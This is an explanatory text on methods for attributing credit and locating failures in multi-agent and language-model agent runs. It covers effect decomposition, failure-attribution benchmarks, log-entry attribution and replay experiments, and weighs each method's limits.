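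### Scoring an agent by its effect on teammates' choices

A team's outcome is sometimes hard to measure. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose the Intended Cooperation Value, a score that measures how an agent's action changes what its teammates are likely to do. It requires only the agents' policies, not rewards.

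1. Take a step in which all agents acted at once, and replay their actions one at a time in random order.
2. After each action, look up the policies of the agents whose actions have not yet been replayed.
3. Measure how certain each of these agents is about its next move, as the logarithm of the number of available actions minus the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are.
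4. Credit the agent that just acted with the change in its teammates' certainty, and average over orders and steps.

For example, a teammate that chooses between four moves with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits and a certainty of 0. If another agent opens a door and the teammate will now definitely walk through it, the entropy falls to 0 and the certainty rises to 2 bits, so the agent that opened the door gets a credit of 2 bits. The method compares the teammate's certainty after the action with its certainty just before, so it implicitly uses a baseline in which that agent stands still for one step.

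Selmonaj and colleagues compared this score with the change in the teammates' value functions, which do use rewards. In a foraging game, three agents have to surround the same apple. When one moved below the apple, the others became more certain about where to go, and their expected return rose. Averaged over 500 episodes, the two measures largely agreed.

In a game of tag, the prey became more certain of its next move when predators came close, probably because it had to flee, but its expected return fell. Greater certainty can therefore mean either that an agent has received help or that it has run out of options. In simulated football, teammates and opponents had no noticeable average effect on the certainty or expected return of the player with the ball over 50 episodes. In a single match, however, both measures changed around the time of the goals, so averages can hide what happened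 at a particular moment.

The method assumes that agents can see the full state. Despite its name, the score doesn't show what an agent intended. An agent that opens a door by accident gets the same credit as one that opens it to let a teammate through. Testing for intention requires experiments such as blocking the door and checking whether the agent finds another way to help.

### Splitting the effect of one action

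People asking about a failure often have a particular action in mind. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI system and a clinician treating a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, the AI recommends a treatment, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. In one run the treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation.

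The recorded outcome is 0, so the total effect of the alternative action is 0.82. It has two sources, because the new treatment changes the patient's condition and also changes what the AI and the clinician do afterwards. To separate them, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three outcomes:

- Y₀, the recorded outcome, which is 0.
- Y₁, the expected outcome if the clinician gives vasopressors and everything else responds. This is about 0.82.
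- M, the expected outcome if the treatment at step 10 stays as recorded, but the AI and the clinician later act as they would have acted after vasopressors. This is about 0.374.

The total effect is then

Y₁ − Y₀ = (M − Y₀) + (Y₁ − M).

The part that passes through the agents' later actions is M − Y₀ = 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. The rest, Y₁ − M = 0.446, passes through the patient's state.

An engineer can also measure the environment's part by giving the vasopressors, keeping all later actions as recorded, and subtracting Y₀ from the result. This difference is the direct effect from the discussion of earlier time steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that it and the agents' part need not add up to the total.

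Suppose a robot could have unlocked a door, after which a second robot would have carried a parcel through it. In the recorded run, the door stays locked, the second robot stays put, and the delivery fails. Changing only the door or only the second robot's action would not deliver the parcel. Each part of the effect is therefore 0 when measured separately, but the total effect of unlocking the door is 1.

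In this example M is 0, so the formula assigns the entire effect to the environment. It would be equally valid to start from the outcome with an unlocked door and a second robot that stays put. That outcome is also 0, so the entire effect would then go to the agents. The split of 45.6% and 54.4% in the sepsis example therefore depends partly on a convention for dividing effects that need both the agents and the environment. An engineer can compute the split in both orders and report the range.

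### Dividing each part further

Shapley values divide the agents' part of the effect among the individual agents. Agents in the coalition act as they would have acted after the alternative action, and all others repeat their recorded actions. In the sepsis example, the AI's later responses account for more of the effect than the clinician's.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these shares to assign blame. If the clinician could not have predicted the AI's responses, they propose reducing the clinician's blame for the action at step 10 to 73.5%. This implies that the AI's responses account for 26.5% of the total effect, which leaves 19.1 of the agents' 45.6 percentage points to the clinician's own later responses. These figures depend on the convention about joint effects, so they are too uncertain to settle a question of liability.

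The method divides the environment's part among the later states, in proportion to how much knowing the random events at each state would reduce the uncertainty about this part. In the sepsis example, almost all of it goes to the patient's state at step 13. If nothing in the environment or the policies is random, there is no uncertainty to reduce and the method cannot divide this part.

A grid-world experiment shows how to interpret a score of 0. Two agents carry objects to delivery points, and a language model planner tells them what to pick up and where to take it. Triantafyllou and colleagues changed one pickup so that the second agent took a green object instead of a pink one. In response, the planner sent that agent to the green delivery point.

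The second agent received all the credit in the agents' part. The first agent scored 0 because it did not change its behaviour. The planner changed its instruction but also scored 0, because it cannot act on the grid itself. When the second agent is in the coalition, its actions already include its response to the new instruction, and when it is outside the coalition, it ignores the instruction. A planner can therefore redirect an entire team and still score 0.

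When Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the planner's original instruction instead of the pickup, the total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the second agent's actions. The two experiments lead to the same deliveries, so the way the effect is split depends on which action the engineer changes.

For a larger test, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 600 failed sepsis treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. When they measured the effects through the AI and through the clinician separately, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. Shapley values add up by construction, so the more informative result is that the clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached 0 when the clinician never overrode it. The method gave sensible results in simulators, but the experiments did not test whether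 its output helps people understand a failure.

### The causal model behind the split

Calculating what would have happened in a recorded run if an agent had acted differently requires a structural causal model. The model expresses each state and action as a fixed function of earlier events and a random number. The engineer infers which random numbers could have produced the recorded run, changes the action, and runs the model forward with the same numbers.

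As with the two simulators of the robot that followed a sign, the transition probabilities fit more than one model. Suppose treatment A leaves a patient with low or normal blood pressure, and treatment B leaves the patient with normal or high blood pressure, where each outcome has probability 0.5 under its treatment. The patient received A and has low blood pressure. The random number that produced this result would have led to normal blood pressure under B in one model and high blood pressure in another.

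Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such models by assuming *noise monotonicity*. The engineer ranks the possible values, and a larger random number must never produce a lower-ranked one. Ranking blood pressure as low, normal, high gives the first model, and ranking it as normal, low, high gives the second. A ranking is easy to justify for blood pressure, but much less so for a set of treatments or for the sentences a language model might write.

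In the grid world, Triantafyllou and colleagues knew the true causal model, and the true values lay within the standard errors of their estimates. They did not know the true model for the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the experiments with five other randomly chosen rankings and reached similar conclusions. This supports their averages over thousands of actions, but the estimate for a single patient could still change with the ranking.

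The method also needs every agent's policy and many simulated runs. The number of coalitions doubles with each additional agent, although sampling can reduce the computation. In the grid world, the language model took up more than 90% of the simulation time, even though it only gave short instructions.

### Finding the agent responsible for a failed run

Engineers rarely have a causal model of a team of language-model agents. They usually have only a log of the messages the agents wrote, the web searches they made and the code they ran. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the responsible agent by having another language model read the log.

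*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, one designed by hand and the others assembled by an algorithm. The agents had to answer practical questions that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. For each failure, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

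The experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations. They resolved these cases by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using a language model as a judge:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a decisive mistake.
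- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On the logs of the hand-designed system, the best accuracy for naming the step was 8.77%.

Whether a step counts as decisive depends on what else may change when it is corrected. Under the definition by Zhang and colleagues, all later actions are corrected too. Taken literally, this makes the earliest mistake decisive even if it was harmless. Suppose one agent misspells a name at step 2, without consequences, and another misreads a table at step 9. Correcting step 2 and everything after it leads to success, so the misspelling would count as decisive. The experts were told to look for the most severe mistakes, which avoids this result but relies on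 their judgement.

### What the judge gets to see

The logs in Who&When contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the missing inputs prevent developers from reliably finding the mistake in at least 21% of the logged failures. For example, if an agent reports a wrong date, the log may not show whether it misread a web page or received the wrong date from another agent.

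The TraceElephant benchmark records each agent's prompts, the messages it could see and the results of its tool calls. It contains 220 failures from three systems, one of which is a single agent made up of several modules. The benchmark also includes the running systems, so a judge can rerun a suspicious step. The table shows the average accuracy of a judge that can search the record and has the correct answer to the task.

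| Information available to the judge | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Inputs helped more than reruns did. Reruns may still be useful, since the judge reran only single steps and only after choosing its candidates from the record. Without the correct answer to the task, accuracy with reruns fell to 60.6% for identifying the agent and 27.6% for identifying the step. The judges were language models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

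Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, the hand-designed system that Who&When also uses. The judge found the right step for 8% of the mistakes in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible problem until much later, while a failed tool call shows up immediately. This is a serious limitation because most of Magentic-One's decisive mistakes happened early.

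Later methods have also improved results on Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares its own method with ten others, including the three that Zhang and colleagues tested. One of the newer methods, SDBL, identified the right step in 27.8% of the hand-designed system's failures and 39.7% of the others, compared with 5.2% and 15.9% for a judge that reads the whole log at once. SDBL identified the right agent in 68.5% and 63.5% of failures, respectively. An engineer can use such a method to decide where to look first, but its answer still needs checking.

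### Failures with more than one culprit

All these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that each failure has one right answer. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 4, and a checking agent approves it at step 6. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Who&When would blame the research agent, because it counts the earliest decisive error. TraceElephant would blame the checking agent, because the team could still have recovered until the checker approved the invented fact. Both rules are reasonable, and they lead to different repairs.

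*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such ambiguity is common. For each of the 289 logs in its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and wrote what the agent should have done instead. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an expert who expects the team to begin with a web search blames the step that starts with code, while another considers that strategy acceptable and blames a later step.

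MP-Bench keeps all the experts' answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. In and colleagues found that several answers sampled from the same language model covered many of the experts' different views. They conclude that the poor results on earlier benchmarks came mostly from assuming a single culprit rather than from a lack of ability in the models.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Expert disagreement shows that a single label can penalise reasonable answers. But experts can also disagree because one of them has overlooked something, and a judge that gives several answers is more likely to match someone. The TraceElephant results also show that missing inputs explain part of the low accuracy. Its annotators often agreed without discussion, with first-round agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

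Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes the benchmark Who&When Pro, whose developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This produced 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. Because each label is based on an actual change in the outcome, it is more reliable than an expert's guess about what a correction would have done. But the method leaves out failures that need two mistakes, and inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even with this method, some runs have several acceptable answers.

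When a failure involves two mistakes, an engineer who can rerun the system should correct each one separately and then both together. If either correction alone is enough, as with the invented fact, the engineer can choose the one that is easier or more likely to prevent similar failures. If the run succeeds only when both are corrected, blaming one agent is misleading. Some methods can identify more than one faulty component. *POIROT* (2026), for example, predicts a set of them instead of always naming one.

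An engineer who runs the same team of agents every day can also use its earlier failures to diagnose new ones. *EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of three systems by type and found that each system had only three types. In a system that writes code, for example, 48% of failures came from incorrect code, 34% from splitting the task up badly and 17% from running out of rounds. The method compares each new run with past failures, and its F1 score for diagnosing the failure was between 63% and 79%. These results are preliminary, and the method depends on correct diagnoses of the earlier failures.

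## Finding what went wrong in a run of a language-model agent

Most systems keep the run of a language-model agent as a text log of its instructions, the user's messages, the agent's own reasoning and memory notes, and its tool calls with their results. Suppose an airline's agent handles a request to change a flight, and the log has six entries:

1. The airline's rules for changing bookings.
2. The customer's request to move a flight from Thursday to Friday.
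3. A call to the booking system, which returns the current Thursday flight.
4. A note in the agent's memory, which wrongly gives the new date as Thursday.
5. A search for Thursday flights, which returns a list of flight numbers.
6. The booking of a later flight on Thursday.

The failure becomes visible in entry 6, but the mistake is in entry 4. To find the mistake, an engineer can score how much each entry contributed to the booking, have another language model review the log, or rerun the agent from partway through the run with one entry changed.

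### Choosing what to score

An engineer can score tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), sentences, whole messages, or steps that combine a tool call with its result. Larger units need less computation. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis (2026) collected for *ReplayRCA* have 66 steps and about 14,300 tokens on average, so for an average run, leave-one-out needs 66 altered logs to score steps and about 14,300 to score tokens. Single tokens also carry little meaning, but a score for a long search result doesn't show which line mattered. A tool call and its result are best kept together because the agent never sees a result it did not request.

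Shapley attribution can also treat the parts of the system as players. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates Shapley values for an agent's tools, which is feasible because an agent can usually still run without one of them. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object to doing the same with perception, planning, reasoning and tool use, because these modules depend on each other and most coalitions are therefore undefined or certain to fail.

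Their conclusion that SHAP cannot attribute credit in such a system needs qualifying. If a system with a missing module scores 0, the Shapley values exist, as they do for the product x₁x₂. But with four essential modules, each gets 1/4 of the credit in every successful run, and in a failed run there is no credit to divide, so the scores are correct but do not help to find a fault.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that explanations of the modules do not combine into an explanation of the system:

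- The explanations have different forms. A saliency map for perception, attention weights for reasoning and a log of tool calls have no common scale.
- An error can surface several steps after it occurs. A misread image at step t may limit the reasoning at t + 2, lead to the wrong tool at t + 4 and cause a visible failure at t + 7.
- A system that serves many users at once produces thousands of overlapping explanations, and it may be unclear whether a request failed because of a bad decision or because another request was using the same resource.

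The paper calls for tools that trace causes across a whole run, and proposes judging them by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. It has no experiments, so it doesn't show that a system-level method solves the problem it identifies.

### Reviewing whole runs with a checklist

Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with log review. They started with a task that suits attribution, classifying job adverts as IT or non-IT. They measured the stability of the feature rankings by rank correlation across perturbed inputs, which was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

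They then collected agent runs on two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and AssistantBench has 33 tasks that require searching the web. The agents used o4-mini and GPT-4.1, respectively. Another model, GPT-5, read each log without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked violations of six requirements. The paper gives the results as shares, which correspond to these counts for the airline tasks:

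| Requirement violated | Failed runs (of 19) | Successful runs (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the state consistently | 10 | 6 |
| Act in line with the user's goal | 12 | 13 |
| Follow a coherent plan | 4 | 4 |
| Notice errors and recover from them | 13 | 21 |
| Choose suitable tools | 5 | 9 |
| Call tools correctly | 6 | 14 |

Inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs (53%) as in successful ones (19%). Agents succeeded in 38% of the runs with this violation and 74% of those without it. The wrong date in the flight example is this kind of mistake. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs, and Chaduvula and colleagues suggest this may be because these errors were minor and recoverable.

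The samples are small. Fisher's exact test on the state-tracking counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for six requirements. On AssistantBench, unsuitable tool choices occurred in 15 of the 31 failed runs and neither of the 2 successful ones, so the paper gives an infinite ratio. But if 15 of the 33 runs were picked at random, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run was among them.

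The paper's success counts also conflict. Its summary lists 28 successes and 22 failures for the airline tasks, but the shares above fit only 31 and 19. For AssistantBench it gives 2 successes out of 33 (6%) but reports an accuracy of 17.39%.

To connect the two approaches, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. Acting in line with the goal had the highest average absolute score (0.47), followed by state tracking and correct tool calls (both 0.42). In a logistic regression, a mark's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between the mark and its average, so of two marks with equal coefficients, the one that divides the runs more evenly gets the higher average absolute score. If the averages cover all 50 runs, state tracking had a slightly larger coefficient than acting in line with the goal (0.97 against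 0.95) and ranked lower only because the judge marked it in 16 runs, compared with 25 for acting in line with the goal.

These SHAP scores explain the small model's predictions, not the agent's actions. The experiment did not apply SHAP or LIME to the agent, so it does not test the paper's claim that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose failed runs. It does show that scores for the six marks cannot locate a mistake, because the marks do not record where it happened.

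The checklist can point an engineer to a faulty entry, but Chaduvula and colleagues did not compare its marks with human reviewers' judgments or test them with reruns. They acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. They propose that every explanation include the evidence from the run and a check of the explanation's reliability. In the flight example, these could be the marked violation, the note with the wrong date, and a rerun with the date corrected.

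### Scoring the entries in a log

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides 1,351 annotated runs for testing how well attribution finds the cause of an action. The actions to explain include 409 that served the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals of unsafe requests. For each, the label names one earlier entry as the main cause. The benchmark tests two methods, where y is the recorded action and c₁, c₂, … are the log entries before it:

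- The incremental method reveals the log one entry at a time. Entry i scores log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁), the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the action.
- Leave-one-out removes entry i from the complete log and measures how much the average log-probability of the action's tokens falls.

Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 54% of the 1,349 runs evaluated, compared with 37% for the incremental method. The labels can also be used to score a simple baseline that always names the entry just before the action.

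| Action explained | Always the latest entry | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, cause is the latest entry | Leave-one-out, cause is further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served the user's task | 29% | 62% | 37% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 36% | 34% | 54% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 50% | 15% | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| All | 38% | 37% | 54% | 92% | 30% |

Overall, the incremental method did no better than always naming the latest entry. Leave-one-out did better, but much of its success came in runs where the cause was right before the action. For unsafe actions, its accuracy fell from 85% to 37% when the cause was further back. The 100% in the first row is weak evidence, because only the system instructions and the user's request came before the action in those runs.

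When the cause of an ordinary task action was further back in the run, the incremental method found it in 47% of cases and leave-one-out found it in 12%. The cause of such actions is typically the user's request, which can raise the probability of the final action as soon as it appears. By the end of the run, later entries may contain the same information, in which case removing the request changes little.

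### Why removal misses distant and duplicated causes

Suppose the model gives the recorded Thursday booking a probability of 0.9 given the whole log. Without the mistaken note in entry 4, the probability is still 0.85, because the search results list only Thursday flights. Without the search in entry 5, the model has no source for the flight number, and the probability falls to 0.001. The leave-one-out score, the drop in the log-probability of the whole action, is 0.06 for the note and 6.8 for the search. The search ranks first, although the agent searched for Thursday flights only because of the note.

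Leave-one-out keeps all later entries as recorded, so it measures only the direct effect of an entry. The note affects the booking almost entirely through the search, and measuring that effect requires a rerun.

Duplicates cause a similar problem at any distance. If the agent also writes the wrong date in a plan, and either copy is enough to produce the search, removing just one copy has little effect, so both score about 0 for the search. The incremental method would credit the first copy, but it would still rank the search above the note when explaining the booking, because the model cannot predict the flight number before seeing the search results.

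The benchmark provides further evidence of this pattern. For some unsafe actions, the labels also mark earlier entries that prepared the action and intermediate steps that carried it out. The three entries with the highest leave-one-out scores included, on average, 64% to 90% of the intermediate steps, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21% to 29% of the preparatory entries.

These figures measure agreement with labels made with a language model's help. The paper's introduction says people reviewed the annotations, but its description of the procedure mentions only automatic format checks and a language-model reviewer. The paper also says that some runs may have other plausible explanations. If a label is wrong, a correct attribution counts as an error.

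### From the influential entry to the sentence

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage method that also applies to runs that did not fail. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. The customer may be happy and there is no error message, but the company would want to know why the agent issued the refund. The method traces it to a memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings.

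The first stage is the incremental method. The second stage scores each sentence in the high-scoring entries by combining two measurements. Let C be the log up to and including the entry, s the sentence and a the action.

- The *drop* is log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s), which measures whether the sentence is necessary.
- The *hold* is log p(a | s) − log p(a | C), which measures whether the sentence is sufficient alone.

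The score is their sum. Since log p(a | C) cancels out, the score equals log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s), so it compares the sentence alone with the rest of the context.

The hold, which tests each sentence alone, makes the method less vulnerable to duplicates than leave-one-out. Suppose the action has a probability of 0.8 with the full log, and a decisive sentence appears twice. Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant sentence, because the other copy remains. If the action has a probability of 0.3 given one copy alone and 0.001 given the irrelevant sentence alone, the combined scores are −1.0 and −6.7, so the copies rank first. However, in a run, the model would never see a single sentence without instructions or tools. Sentences that matter only in combination can also score poorly.

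In one test case, an agent that was supposed to encourage frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The entry with the highest attribution score was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid off, and its highest-scoring sentence was about earning $800 with the laptop. This suggests that the agent generalised too far from one good experience. Qian and colleagues did not report a rerun without this message, so its influence on the recommendation is a hypothesis.

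They built eight such cases with Llama-3.1-70B, and five people marked the sentences most likely to have influenced the action. A sentence counted as correct only if all five marked it. The top-ranked sentence was correct in 93.75% of the entries tested, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct out of 16, so the advantage may come from only two entries. The test also ranked sentences only within entries that the first stage had already selected. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, which takes its incremental method from this paper, that kind of selection found the labelled cause in only 37% of runs.

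### Rerunning the agent with one step changed

Replay restores the run to an earlier point, changes one step and lets the agent continue. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples a step from the same model, runs the agent forward many times and compares the failure rate with the recorded failure. The simplest version tests each step separately.

Suppose the airline's agent writes the wrong date in 20% of its attempts, and a wrong date always leads to a wrong booking. Redrawing entry 4 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 20%. Redrawing entry 3 does the same, because the agent then also writes a new note. Redrawing entry 5 changes nothing, because the wrong date is already in the memory. Shah identifies the cause as the latest step for which redrawing still has a statistically significant effect, here the note in entry 4, and calls it the *point of commitment*.

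Single-step tests assign too much total credit when two steps cause a failure together. Shah built an artificial example with a known answer, in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. His figures imply that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the later one, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the later step lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing can lower the failure rate by at most 0.91.

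Shapley values divide this 0.91 between the steps. The value of a coalition is the failure rate when its steps stay as recorded and all others are redrawn. Each of the two steps gets 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.09) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455. From sampled runs, Shah estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. This shows that the estimator works on small models built for the purpose, but Shah did not test it on a benchmark of real agent failures and excludes real tools with side effects.

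Redrawing can miss mistakes the agent almost always makes. If the agent wrote the wrong date in 95% of attempts, redrawing the note would lower the failure rate only to 95%, which would be hard to detect. Replacing the note with a correct one would still show that the date matters. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses this kind of replacement. A language model proposes several corrections for a step, and the method reruns everything after that step. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success.

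That rule can credit a correction for a success that was due to luck, because a failed agent sometimes succeeds on another attempt. If each rerun has a 28% chance of success without any useful correction, at least one of five reruns will succeed about 80% of the time.

### Subtracting the effect of trying again

Canale and Soulis control for such luck in their benchmark ReplayRCA. Their agents work in a simulated online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct the inventory. The benchmark uses 62 failures of agents that had usually failed the same task in fresh attempts. A language model reads the complete log and names one step and one replacement action. The system restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also repeats the agent's own action at that step and lets the agent continue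 five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

The placebo matters because repeating the agent's own action at a random step led to success in 27.7% of continuations. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points and the worst scored 32.3. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were 5 failures that no model could repair.

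In one run, nine models each replaced the email at step 43. Seven of the replacements led to success in all five continuations and the other two in four of five, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model replaced the refund at step 42, and this proposed correction did worse than the placebo, failing in all five continuations while the placebo succeeded in three.

Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first, with 87%, but was eighth at repairing runs. Across models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.43, so agreement with a label is a poor substitute for testing a repair. Labels can also be easy to guess. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one system of the benchmark Who&When Pro, the recorded reasoning stops where researchers inserted the error.

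Canale and Soulis acknowledge that correcting a step can fix a run even if the problem began earlier. In the flight example, the mistake was in the note, but replacing the Thursday search with a Friday search might also lead to the right booking.

### Where a coding agent loses its chance of success

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how an agent's chance of success changes during a run. They restarted a coding agent many times from different steps of its failed runs and recorded how often it then solved the task. If the success rate is lower after a step than before it, that step reduced the agent's chance of success.

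Researchers studied 47 failed runs on software-repair tasks that the agent solved in 2 to 6 of 8 attempts, restarting each run an average of 331 times. In 30 of the runs, the chance of success declined gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run. In one run, the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the code. Before this step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none did.

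Four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, also read the logs and marked the earliest mistake. Of their 188 answers, 7 named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. Shen and colleagues measured that chance just before and after 95 of the marked steps, and it did not drop at 64 of them. A human annotator did somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of 10 measured steps. The GPT-6 models also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

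These results are strong evidence against using the step marked by a model to decide when to restart an agent. In an offline estimate, restarting at the best measured point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the marked step lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

These results are weaker evidence that the marked steps were not mistakes. The measurement compares each step with what the agent would usually do, so if the agent almost always makes the same mistake, its chance of success is already low before the step and barely falls after it. The measurement also missed some small drops. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, a fall from 40% to 30% would look like no drop about a third of the time. Even the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of simulated repetitions, so the 7 out of 188 partly reflects uncertainty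 about which step that was.

The models in ReplayRCA could often repair a run, while those in this study seldom found the largest drop. The two tests have different criteria for success. In ReplayRCA, the models were free to choose a late step, where a correction can undo an early mistake. Many of its tasks also depended on a single overlooked fact, such as an outdated policy, while most of the coding failures developed gradually.

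### Restoring the state accurately

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same state the agent was in. Shen and colleagues repeated the recorded commands in a fresh environment and compared every output with the original. They reconstructed 70 of 94 runs and excluded the others because some outputs varied between executions. A study limited to runs that can be repeated exactly may therefore miss some kinds of failure.

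Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a restored state can look identical to the original and still behave differently. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a simulation where tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they included it, every copy matched the original.

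The final results were the same in all conditions, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed rule in place of a language model, and it is unclear how much such differences would affect a real agent. Still, engineers can easily follow Pakhomov and Nijkamp's recommendation to continue an unedited copy and compare it with the original run. If a hosted model gives different answers to the same input, they can compare success rates over many continuations instead. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly checks which reconstructed states are suitable for further analysis before drawing conclusions from them.

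The engineer also has to delete everything after the edited entry. If the Thursday search stayed in the log, a rerun with the corrected note would measure only the note's direct effect on the booking.

### Comparing attribution, log review and replay

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The log and the model's probabilities for the recorded action | Which entries or sentences made the action more likely, given the rest of the log | Causes that acted through later entries, or that appear more than once |
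| Log review | A complete log and a reviewer | Possible mistakes, and which kinds are more common in failed runs | Whether correcting a mistake would have changed the result |
| Replay with a redrawn step | The agent, a restorable environment, a test of success and many runs | Where the agent lost its chance of success | Mistakes that the agent almost always makes |
| Replay with a replaced step | The same, plus a proposed correction and a placebo | Whether the correction repairs the run | Whether the problem began at an earlier step |

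Attribution is possible without a working copy of the environment, but not if the model's provider returns only text. Log review needs the least access, and it is the only one of these methods that works when only the log of a run remains. Replay provides the strongest evidence, but it can take many restarts. In a simulation by Shen and colleagues, testing the step marked by a judge model before searching the rest of the run reduced the average number of restarts only from 276 to 255, because the measurements confirmed the marked step in just 40 of 940 attempts.

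Testing one specific correction takes far fewer runs than searching for the largest drop. In the flight example, a reviewer who compares the customer's request with the agent's note would quickly see that the dates differ. An engineer with a test copy of the booking system can then correct the date, delete the later entries and run the agent five times, then run it five more times with the wrong date left in. If the corrected runs book a Friday flight and the others don't, the airline can tell the customer that the wrong date in the note caused the mistake. Without a test copy, the airline can say only that the note contained the wrong date and that the agent then searched for and booked a flight on that date.
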